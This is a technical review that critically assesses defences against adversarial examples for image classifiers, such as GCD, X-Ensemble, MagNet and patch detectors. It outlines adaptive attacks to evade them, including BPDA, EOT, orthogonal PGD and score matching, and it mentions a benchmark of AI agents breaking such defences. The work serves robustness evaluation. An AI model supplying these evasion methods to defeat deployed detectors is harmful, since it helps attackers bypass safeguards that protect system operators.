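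The results for untargeted attacks raise the same doubt. An image that passes the detector and gets the attacker's chosen wrong label also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so the best untargeted attack can't do worse than a targeted one on the same images with the same limits. Yet on CIFAR-10, targeted DDN succeeded on every image, while untargeted DDN succeeded on 1.4%. Targeted attacks had the higher success rate in seven of the nine pairs that can be compared. DeepFool's 73.4% success rate on CIFAR-10 also suggests that untargeted DDN was weaker than it could have been, since DDN could have used any of those images too.

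The published success rates are therefore lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The highest rates are 94.1% on MNIST (with very visible changes), 100% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on ImageNet.

How GCD combines its two sub-detectors may also help the attacker. Against untargeted DDN on MNIST, the gradient network alone let 0.4% of attacks through, but the full detector let through 94.1%. GCD uses the output of whichever network is more confident, so the attacker needs to fool only one of them. If the gradient network assigns a 95% probability that an image is adversarial, the attacker can make the pixel network assign a 96% probability that it is benign. Adding the pixel network raised the attack success rate in seven of the 24 tests and lowered it in 15. Some of these differences may only reflect how well each attack searched for adversarial examples.

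### X-Ensemble's joint attack

Wang and colleagues extended the extra-class method by adding a class for each of four sub-detectors: the pixel network and those for vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They left out the layer-wise relevance network because they could not differentiate its map. An attack had to make the classifier assign the chosen wrong label and get the image past all four sub-detectors.

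The table compares the accuracy of the whole pipeline under this attack with its accuracy under the same algorithms used by an unaware attacker:

| Dataset | Attack (targeted) | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CW | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DDN | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0.74 | 0.69 |
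| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | CW | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to fool the classifier and all the sub-detectors at once. But in three of the nine tests, X-Ensemble did better against the adaptive attacker than against the one unaware of the defence, and in two it did equally well. Its average accuracy over all nine was 0.786 against the adaptive attacker and 0.781 against the unaware one. Knowing about the defence can't be a disadvantage, because an adaptive attacker can always submit the unaware attacker's images, so the adaptive attack's optimisation was probably failing.

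On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack left out the relevance network, which might explain some of this. That can't explain the ImageNet results, because X-Ensemble's ImageNet detector had no relevance network and the attack covered the whole detector.

Wang and colleagues did not test an untargeted version, saying that their method works only with targeted algorithms. But an attacker who will accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack for each wrong label, or add the losses instead. An adaptive attacker could also reuse the unaware attacker's untargeted PGD images, so X-Ensemble's accuracy against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.41, below the 0.67 to 0.71 in the table. Reusing FGSM images similarly limits its accuracy to at most 0.60 on ImageNet, and reusing untargeted PGD images limits it to at most 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST.

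The joint attack also does not target the rectifier, although failed rectification probably caused most of X-Ensemble's errors on those PGD images. An adaptive attacker could target such failures by searching for images that the fine-tuned copy of the classifier mislabels after masking. Because the mask is random, the attacker would average the gradient over several masks at each step. Li and colleagues report that GCD's rectifier did about as well on adaptive attacks as on attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, but they give no figures, and their adaptive attacks, like the joint attack, aimed to evade the detector.

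### Gradients of gradients

The gradient-based sub-detectors may have made an attacker's search harder without making the defence much stronger. To fool a network that takes a gradient map as input, the attacker needs to know how the map changes as the pixels change, which is the gradient of a gradient. In a network built from ReLUs, that second gradient is often zero.

If a score equals max(0, 3x), its gradient is 3 for every positive x. Slightly changing x leaves that gradient the same, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow to alter the gradient map. In a larger ReLU network, the map also stays constant until a change in the image switches a unit on or off. The map then jumps, but the attacker's gradient cannot be used to predict this.

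This applies to X-Ensemble's vanilla-gradient map if the map uses the raw class score. If it uses the probability, the map also varies smoothly with the classifier's confidence, so an attacker can follow its gradient. The integrated-gradients map includes each pixel's difference from a blank image, so it varies with the pixel even where the classifier's gradient is constant.

Another X-Ensemble test fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues built images to fool one sub-detector at a time, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over targeted PGD, CW and DDN. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the pixel and integrated-gradient networks, but only 63% to 69% against the vanilla-gradient and guided-backpropagation ones. An attacker could try to raise the lower success rates by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape while building the attack,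 then checking the images on the real network.

When Wang and colleagues tested the same images on the whole detector, 26% to 45% evaded it. Only 10% or 11% of those also fooled the classifier. They take this as further evidence that fooling both is very hard, but they describe the images as aimed at the sub-detectors and mention no attempt to make the classifier err. An error rate of about 10% is unsurprising, since the classifier mislabels 8% of unaltered Fashion-MNIST images and 14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

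### Attacking a random forest

X-Ensemble combines its sub-detectors with a random forest, and Wang and colleagues write that they know of no algorithm that can attack such a model directly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had published two such algorithms in 2016, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*.

Their attacks don't need a gradient. A forest's output depends only on which side of each threshold the inputs lie, so the attacker can search over combinations of threshold tests. Suppose one tree flags an input if a > 0.5, another if a > 0.7 and a third if b > 0.3, and the majority decides. All three trees flag an input with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Lowering a to 0.5 would change two votes, with an L2 size of 0.3. Lowering a to 0.7 and b to 0.3 would also change two votes, with an L2 size of only 0.14.

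Real forests have far too many combinations to check by hand. Kantchelian and colleagues write the thresholds and votes as constraints and use an integer-programming solver to find the smallest change to an input that makes the forest give the wrong answer. Their second algorithm is faster but doesn't guarantee the smallest change. In their tests on handwritten digits, random forests were very easy to fool. In 2020, Chong Zhang, Huan Zhang and Hsieh published a much faster search in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*.

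These algorithms don't break X-Ensemble on their own. Its forest receives 15 numbers, three from each of five networks, and the attacker controls only the pixels. A tree attack can find sub-detector outputs that the forest would accept, but the attacker must still find an image that produces them. Even so, this could be easier than the joint attack, which required all four networks to classify the image as benign, though the forest might not require that. The attacker could also use a decision-based attack, which needs only the pipeline's final outputs and so works whether or not its parts have gradients.

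### GraphRectify's detector-aware tests

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify's detector with the combined loss, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (pictures of house numbers), with three random seeds.

The detector's average AUC was 0.877, including versions adapted to a new classifier with as little as 1% of the training data. The average was 0.918 for versions that had a quarter or all of the data. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.877 means the detector catches about half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attacks did fool the classifier, which was right on only 9% of the attacked images.

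They were less consistent at evading the detector:

| Attack | Steps | GraphRectify's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| CW-style, L∞ | 40 | 0.885 |
| APGD-style | 100 | 0.912 |

The APGD-style attack is a version of PGD that reduces its step size as it runs and keeps the best image it finds. It used the most steps, yet the detector detected its images most easily. So did the three other detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on the new classifier.

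The combined loss may be responsible, because it weights both terms equally and the classifier's loss can keep growing after the label is wrong. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1% on one image, and the detector gives that image a 10% chance of being adversarial. Its score is 4.6 − 0.1 = 4.5. For a second image the figures are 0.001% and 90%, so its score is 11.5 − 2.3 = 9.2. The attack would therefore choose the second image, which the detector would flag, over the first, which would have fooled both models. A longer search may find more images like the second.

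Failed attacks might also partly explain FGSM's lower AUC, if they look more like benign images. But the classifier's accuracy averaged 9% over the four attacks, so it misclassified at least 64% of the FGSM images.

A stronger test would drop the classifier's error from the attack's objective once the image is misclassified, and would try several weights for the detector's loss. For each image, the attacker could then keep the misclassified version that the detector scores as least likely to be adversarial. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

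## Attacks by independent researchers

Outside researchers have broken many defences that had passed their designers' own tests. None of the attacks described here targeted GCD or X-Ensemble, but several targeted defences that share a part with them, such as a random mask or a detector that relies on the decision boundary. These attacks suggest only by analogy that GCD and X-Ensemble might also be vulnerable, and the analogy is stronger the more closely the shared part matches.

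### MagNet's detectors and reformer

MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, is built from autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. Meng and Chen trained them only on benign images, so they should rebuild ordinary pictures well and unusual ones badly. The main type of detector measures the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

where AE(x) is the rebuilt image, and flags x if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector flagged at most 0.1% of a separate set of benign images. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x).

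Unlike GCD, MagNet discards every image that a detector flags and passes the rest through another autoencoder, the "reformer", before classifying them. The detectors are meant to catch large adversarial changes, and the reformer to remove changes too small to detect.

MagNet seemed to work very well against an attacker unaware of the defence. On MNIST, it made the right decision on at least 99% of the images from nine attacks and on 92% of those from the tenth. On CIFAR-10, the figures for ten attacks ranged from 76.3% to 100%, including 93.7% for the L2 version of CW. Accuracy on benign images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Some of the attacks were very weak, though. The undefended MNIST classifier was still right on 96.8% of the images from one FGSM attack, so MagNet's 100% on that attack is little evidence that the defence works.

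Meng and Chen also tried CW on the classifier and reformer together, without the detectors, and accuracy fell to almost 0%. They argued that hardly any defence could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it, so they proposed keeping part of MagNet secret. They trained eight different reformers and had MagNet pick one at random. When the attacker built images against one of the eight, accuracy was between 80% and 82%.

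That figure mostly reflects how often MagNet randomly picks a different reformer from the one the attacker targeted. Accuracy was about 92.5% when the reformers differed and almost 0% when they matched, so with eight reformers the expected accuracy is 7/8 × 92.5%, or about 81%. The test showed that an image built against one reformer rarely fools another, but it did not include an image built against several reformers at once.

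### How MagNet was broken

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, built such images. Their attacker knows the classifier and how MagNet works, but not the parameters of its autoencoders. The attacker trains 32 autoencoders of their own and then minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × (classifier losses after each reformer) + d × (detector scores above their thresholds)

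where c and d set the weights of the two penalties. An image that satisfies all 32 local copies will probably also satisfy the defender's. Carlini and Wagner made their local detectors stricter than MagNet's, so that the images would pass the real ones with room to spare.

| Dataset | Defence | Success rate | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
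| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

A change of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. The published MagNet code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner wrote it themselves, and their copy may have been weaker than the original. But the attack did nearly as well on MNIST, where they had the original code.

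The first penalty requires the classifier to be wrong after the repair. The adaptive attacks in the original evaluations of GCD and X-Ensemble did not include this requirement and were designed only to evade the detector.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, which cleans every image with a network trained on adversarial examples. They succeeded on every image, and the defence raised the average L2 size of the perturbation only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Their attack made the network move the adversarial images about a third further from the originals. A rectifier that masks part of the image could fail in a similar way if the attacker steers the mask onto the object.

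### An unaware attack that also beats MagNet

A later attack needed no knowledge of MagNet. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the undefended classifier with the elastic-net attack (EAD). EAD adds to the CW attack a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). After each step, it cancels every change smaller than a limit β and shrinks the larger ones by β, which concentrates the final change on fewer pixels.

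At their best settings, the CW attack got 10% of its images past MagNet on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, while EAD got 90.2% past it on MNIST and 79.8% on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST result is more convincing than the CIFAR-10 result. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the published results, and CW's 52% success rate on CIFAR-10 suggests their copy was weaker than the original. The changes in the successful EAD images on CIFAR-10 also had an average L2 size of 0.805, compared with 0.126 for CW, which may explain part of the difference between the attacks.

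It is hard to predict how well gradient-guided masking would work against EAD. EAD concentrates its changes on a few pixels, and a small mask is designed to remove such changes. But the detector would have to flag the image first, and X-Ensemble's detector was much less reliable on the one-pixel attack, which also changes very few pixels.

### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, using targeted CW attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried an attacker unaware of the detector, an adaptive attacker, and one who knows the detector's type and how it was trained but not its parameters. The table gives the main results for the unaware and adaptive attackers, with the average L2 size of the perturbations before and after the attack was adapted.

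| Detector | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false alarms | All succeed; 2.05 to 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network looking at pixels | Caught 98% on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false alarms | All succeed; 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST |
| Network looking at inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
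| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Not given | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms | Not given |
| MMD between sets of images | Failed on both datasets | Not given |
| Density of last-layer features | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
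| Disagreement under random dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeed; 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No larger change needed |

Detectors that had performed very well against weak attacks did badly against CW, a stronger attack, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. The inner-layer network, one of these detectors, had caught 99% of images made with FGSM, a weak attack. GCD and X-Ensemble have an advantage over these detectors because their designers trained and tested them on CW.

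The principal-component detector describes each image as a weighted sum of standard patterns. On MNIST, the last patterns had far more weight in adversarial images than in benign ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the image borders, which are almost always black in MNIST and which the attacks had made slightly grey. An attacker can remove the signal by leaving the borders unchanged, and the difference did not appear on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property separates all adversarial images from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues later proposed high input sensitivity as such a property for L2 attacks, though many images got past the detector in their own adaptive tests.

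Carlini and Wagner found that MMD with a standard kernel could not separate CW images from benign ones on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images in each set. *One Stone, Two Birds*, the newer batch defence, also uses MMD but trains its own kernel. The earlier result therefore doesn't refute this defence, but it means that the trained kernel has to provide most of the detection power.

### When the extra-class attack fails

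The extra-class method failed on one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied. GCD and X-Ensemble's designers used this method for their targeted attacks.

That detector runs the classifier many times with dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner added this variation as an extra class, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They attributed this to the scale of the probabilities used to compute the variation, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced the variation against the other terms.

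They then dropped the extra class, held several random versions of the network fixed, and minimised the sum of the classifier losses over all of them. This attack succeeded on 98% of images. The first attempt alone would have made the detector seem fairly robust. Wang and colleagues reported X-Ensemble's results against one version of the extra-class attack, so a similar change of loss function might lower its accuracy considerably.

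X-Ensemble's use of several sub-detectors may not help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked a combination of detectors and found it not much harder to fool than its individual members. They also found that images designed to evade one defence often evaded others. The combinations they broke did not include X-Ensemble's, whose gradient maps may differ more from one another than the detectors in those combinations did.

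### Approximating gradients

Many repair steps have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place and the classifier's score is 4 times the rounded value. A pixel at 0.53 becomes 0.5, and so does one at 0.531, so the gradient is 0 and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower the pixel. Yet raising it to 0.56 would increase the score from 2.0 to 2.4.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If g is the repair step and g(x) is close to x, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but treats g as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient:

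gradient of F(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of F at g(x)

In the example this gives 4, which points the right way. The approximation is rough, so the attack may need more steps.

If the repair is random, one gradient reflects only one random choice, so the attacker averages the gradient over many choices at every step. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose designers claimed they could resist an adaptive attacker. Seven worked largely by making gradients useless. BPDA, EOT and a related method defeated six of these seven completely and partly defeated the other, Defense-GAN, which rebuilds images with a generative network. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on 45% of images.

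One of the six defences was PixelDefend, whose paper had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks of size 0.031 and had described an attack on the whole defence as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this accuracy to 9%. In the tests of X-Ensemble, it slightly outperformed PixelDefend on some attacks, but an adaptive attacker could already break PixelDefend.

### Attacks on random masks

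Total variance minimisation, another defence compared in those tests, is closer to the rectifiers of GCD and X-Ensemble. It drops random pixels and fills the gaps with smooth values. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA to attack both this defence and a second image-rebuilding method. On ImageNet, their targeted attacks succeeded on every image and reduced accuracy to 0%.

ME-Net relies even more directly on masking. It drops a large share of the pixels at random, rebuilds the image with a matrix-estimation method, and classifies it with a model trained on images processed the same way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested ME-Net on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255. The strongest attack by ME-Net's designers, which used BPDA but did not average over masks, left accuracy at 35%. Tramèr and colleagues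 averaged each gradient over 40 random masks, which reduced accuracy to 15%.

They also found that the rebuilding step hardly changed the masked image in the version they studied, so that version of ME-Net was in effect a classifier trained on images with missing pixels. GCD and X-Ensemble essentially use the same kind of classifier on flagged images.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked ME-Net's classifier without any masking, and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Masking at test time therefore seems to have added little to the robustness gained from training. The same might be true of GCD and X-Ensemble, but nobody has published tests that separate the effect of training from that of test-time processing. Their classifiers were also fine-tuned on adversarial images, which could make training more useful than it was for ME-Net.

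Training on weak attacks, however, can leave a model less robust than ordinary adversarial training does. A version of ME-Net trained on adversarial images from the weaker BPDA attack had 32% accuracy under the averaged attack, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives over 40%. GCD and X-Ensemble's classifiers learned from attacks that ignored the mask, so they may have the same problem.

None of these studies tested an attack on a gradient-guided mask. An attacker could run the real masking step in the forward pass, hold the choice of suspect pixels fixed while calculating each gradient, and average the gradients over the random replacements. The mask would often remove changes to suspect pixels, so the averaged gradient would favour pixels that the mask leaves alone. The set of suspect pixels would shift as the image changed, which could make this attack less stable than the one on ME-Net.

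### Matching a benign image

Most of the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues studied had already tried adaptive attacks. All thirteen defences still did worse against the new attacks than their designers had claimed. One of them, "The Odds are Odd", detects adversarial images by adding random noise and watching the classifier's raw scores. For the predicted class and each other class, it calculates

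change = gap before noise − average gap after noise

and flags the image if any change is too large. The following numbers are invented:

| Image | Gap before noise | Gap after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| CW | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |

A detector can spot CW images because noise easily pushes them back over the decision boundary, and PGD images because the classifier is unusually confident about them. To avoid both extremes, Tramèr and colleagues chose a benign image of another class and altered the input until its raw scores matched that image's.

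The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The new attack reduced it to 17%, or 10% for a version using ten kinds of noise. When the attack also matched the scores under noise, the rate fell to 0%, and every image still fooled the classifier. The defence can correct labels only for images it flags, so images that evade the detector keep their wrong labels.

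This is probably the most important result for GCD. GCD's sensitivity signal depends largely on the classifier's confidence, so an adversarial image with the same raw scores as a confidently labelled benign one no longer stands out for being near the decision boundary. Matching those scores does not break GCD on its own, because the attacker would still have to deal with the rest of the sensitivity map and with GCD's pixel network.

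Tramèr and colleagues also broke a detector by Hu and colleagues that the tests of GCD and X-Ensemble used as a baseline. The detector flags an image if noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. To evade detection, an adversarial image must be neither too close to the decision boundary nor too far from it. As with PixelDefend, outperforming this detector against attackers who are unaware of the defence is weak evidence of security.

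Morimoto and colleagues combined their re-attack rectifier with the A²D detector, which also measures how hard it is to change an image's label but flags images whose labels change too easily. An adversarial image whose label is as hard to change as a typical benign image's would probably pass the detector. Even if the detector flagged the image, re-attacking it might produce another wrong label, as often happened with targeted FGSM images.

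### Controlling the sensitivity map

An attacker might also control the gradient map more directly, by adding a term to the attack's loss:

classifier's loss + w × ‖map of x′ − chosen map‖²

where w is a weight. Minimising this would push the image towards the wrong label and the map towards one that looks benign. The same map guides the rectifier, so a successful attacker could also decide which pixels it masks. They might hide the changes that matter among low-scoring pixels and place the high scores on the object, where masking does most harm.

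In ReLU networks the map changes in jumps, which makes the second term hard to optimise. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function might help. So might feature matching, in which the attacker copies a benign image's values at some inner layer. Tramèr and colleagues report that many detectors fail against this. If two images have identical values at one layer, the gradients from the output back to that layer are also identical. The gradients from that layer back to the pixels can still differ, so feature matching gives the attacker only partial control of the map.

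### Orthogonal steps

The attacks on GraphRectify optimised the sum of the classifier's and detector's losses, which can waste steps on a model that is already fooled. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that optimises one loss at a time, using steps that change the other as little as possible.

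Let a be the direction that makes the classifier err fastest and b the direction that makes the detector least suspicious. While the classifier is still right, the attacker moves along

a − (a·b / b·b) × b

which is the part of a at right angles to b. With a = (3, 4) and b = (0, −1), a step along a would make the image look more suspicious. The formula gives (3, 0), which still makes the classifier more likely to err but leaves the detector's score unchanged, provided the step is small. Once the classifier is wrong, the attacker swaps a and b and works on the detector.

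Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack on four recent detectors. The classifiers' accuracy fell to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the images.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes the same rule, but its formula, read in the usual notation, reverses the projection. Anyone who followed it would only rescale the ordinary gradient and might wrongly conclude that the attack fails. The paper proposes training the detector repeatedly on images made to evade it.

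Orthogonal steps solve the problem of balancing two losses, but they don't supply the gradients of gradients that an attack on GCD or X-Ensemble would need.

### Do larger changes and higher costs count?

Designers often reply that successful attacks need more computing time or larger changes to the image. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument about time, and see no difference in robustness between a defence that takes one second to attack and one that takes ten. By that standard, slowing down a DDN attack does not make GCD more robust. Computing time can still matter to an attacker who needs millions of images, but X-Ensemble's gradient maps also add to the defender's computing time.

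The size of the change is a better argument, because a defence that forces an attacker to make visible changes has achieved something. On CIFAR-10, successful attacks needed the following increases in average L2 size:

| Defence | Increase |
|---|---|
| Inner-layer detector | 1.3 times |
| GCD, targeted DDN | 1.4 times |
| MagNet | 1.5 times |
| APE-GAN | 1.7 times |
| GCD, untargeted DeepFool | 2.2 times |
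| Dropout detector | about 5 times |

GCD's increases are close to those of defences that Carlini and Wagner regard as broken, though the comparison is rough because the attacks and classifiers differ.

Dropout did best, and was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner say they did not completely break. The changes needed to fool it were still invisible in their judgement, with an average L2 size of 1.1, or about five brightness steps per value if spread evenly. Dropout's result gives some support for using randomness in a defence, as GCD and X-Ensemble do. But ME-Net also used randomness, and its accuracy fell to 15% under attacks with a limit of 8/255.

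GCD's best result was on MNIST, where untargeted DDN needed changes 13 times as large, but this result may not carry over to other datasets. In the ten-detector study, the detector based on feature density forced the largest changes on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of adversarial images as more normal than the originals.

### Automating the attacks

These attacks took a lot of expert time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work by measuring how many defences against adversarial examples AI agents could break without help.

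One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Another agent, using a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on research code, which is often harder to understand and run.

The figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. Even then, the better agent could break about one in five real defences without an expert designing the attack. To break those defences, an attacker would mainly need computing time.

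## Finding and masking adversarial patches

Masking works better against visible patches than against faint changes to a whole image. An L∞ attack may alter every pixel, so a mask that removed all of the attack would remove the image too. A patch attack changes only one region, so a mask over that region removes the whole attack, however strongly the attacker changed the pixels, and usually leaves most of the object visible.

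*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy a perfect mask would restore. On ImageNet photographs, patches covering 2% of the picture cut one classifier's accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%. Painting over exactly the patched pixels brought it back to 81.42%, with no extra training of the classifier. On RESISC-45, a set of remote-sensing photographs, the patches covered 9% of the picture, and perfect masks restored accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 92.9% before the attack, presumably because a larger patch hides more of the scene. In practice, a defender doesn't have a perfect mask and has to find the patch first.

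### Early defences that removed patches

Two early defences looked for patches with simple gradient rules. Digital Watermarking (2018) masks dense clusters of pixels where the loss has a large gradient, much as GCD does. Local Gradient Smoothing (2019) looks instead at differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, because patches tend to have abrupt textures. It multiplies each pixel value by

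1 − λ × g

where g is the local brightness change, rescaled and set to zero in smooth areas, and λ is the strength of the smoothing. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.3 keeps only 31% of its value.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked both defences on ImageNet with BIM, first ignoring the defence and then taking it into account. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

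| Defence | Attacker | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Unaware | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | Unaware | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Both attacks were simple. For Local Gradient Smoothing, Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step when they calculated the attacker's gradient. For Digital Watermarking, they used BPDA to approximate the gradient through the masking step. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, so an attacker free to choose the position could have done at least as well.

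The Digital Watermarking result is the most direct evidence so far about masks that follow the loss gradient. Masking the pixels with the largest gradients gave almost no protection once the attacker knew about it. GCD differs in choosing randomly among the suspect pixels and in using a fine-tuned classifier, either of which might help it.

### Testing a suspicious region on other pictures

An influential region may be a patch or just the object in the photograph. SentiNet and Jujutsu distinguish the two by pasting the region onto other pictures. Both are designed for universal patches, which force the same wrong label on almost any picture. A piece of a real object rarely has this effect.

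*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) starts from the Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted label and keeps everything above 15% of the map's peak. The region it keeps may include part of the real object as well as the patch, so SentiNet also cuts the picture into segments, classifies each one, and takes the two most confident labels other than the predicted one. It makes a heat map for each of these labels and removes from the first region any areas they share with it. If a patch makes the classifier label a dog "toaster", this should remove the dog and leave the patch.

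SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many the classifier labels "toaster". A large benign region can also change many labels, since it may contain a whole object and cover the one underneath. As a control, SentiNet pastes random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures and records the classifier's average confidence. The classifier stays confident when the noise is the size of a small patch, but not when it is the size of a large object. SentiNet fits a curve to these two measurements for clean pictures and flags any picture that lies well above it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

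In the main test, a patch covering about 25% of the picture fooled a VGG-16 network on 338 of 400 ImageNet photographs. SentiNet detected 333 of the 338 and flagged just under 5% of benign pictures. It took about 2.5 seconds per image and has no step for recovering the right label. Chou and colleagues suggest that the mask could be used to recover it, but they don't report a test.

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) added the missing repair step and searched for the patch differently. It scores each pixel by averaging the classifier's gradient over several noisy copies of the picture, then replaces each score with the average of the scores around it, in a window 51 pixels wide. This lowers isolated high scores on the real object, while the dense block of high scores from a patch stays high. Jujutsu then draws a box, covering about 20% of the picture, around the highest remaining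 point.

The defence pastes the contents of the box onto two clean pictures, placing it in the region of each that matters least to that picture's own label. It flags the original only if the classifier then gives both pictures the same label as the original. A box pasted at random may cover the object, and on ImageNet, random positions raised the false-alarm rate from 1.55% to 2.9%.

After flagging a picture, Jujutsu masks the box and fills it in using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images. If the classifier gives the repaired picture a new label, Jujutsu outputs that label. If the label hasn't changed, Jujutsu treats the detection as a false alarm and keeps the original label. This second check, which the re-attack rectifier lacks, reduced the average false-alarm rate from 3.33% to 0.71% while catching 95.86% of attacks.

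Chen and colleagues also compared the GAN with masking alone. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that regained the right label when Jujutsu masked the whole box:

| Dataset | Masking alone | Masking and GAN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.24% | 77.47% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94.19% | 95.51% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 75.12% | 81.39% |
| CelebA (identifying faces) | 48.12% | 64.56% |

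On ImageNet and Imagenette, removing the patch produced nearly all of the improvement. Filling the gap helped most with faces, perhaps because covering part of a face removes features that the classifier needs to tell people apart. These figures must exclude pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack, since its accuracy on untouched Places365 pictures was only 54.45%.

When Chen and colleagues tested SentiNet on ImageNet, it caught 73.04% of attacks and flagged 7.66% of benign pictures, compared with 96.89% and 1.74% for Jujutsu, their own defence. They blame SentiNet's subtraction step, which deletes the patch if it appears in several heat maps. Their patches were also smaller, covering 5% to 7% of the picture, compared with 25% in SentiNet's original tests. Although the comparison comes from a competitor, it suggests that SentiNet's original result doesn't hold for smaller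 patches.

### PatchZero

PatchZero does not depend on how the classifier responds to a region. It relies on the patch looking unnatural. Its detector is a segmentation network, which labels every pixel separately, and it gives each pixel a probability of being untouched. If the probability is above 0.5, the mask value M is 1, otherwise it is 0. The repaired picture is

repaired pixel = M × original pixel + (1 − M) × average pixel

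where the average comes from the whole dataset. PatchZero also widens the masked area by a few pixels, because the detector sometimes misses the patch's border. The classifier itself stays unchanged.

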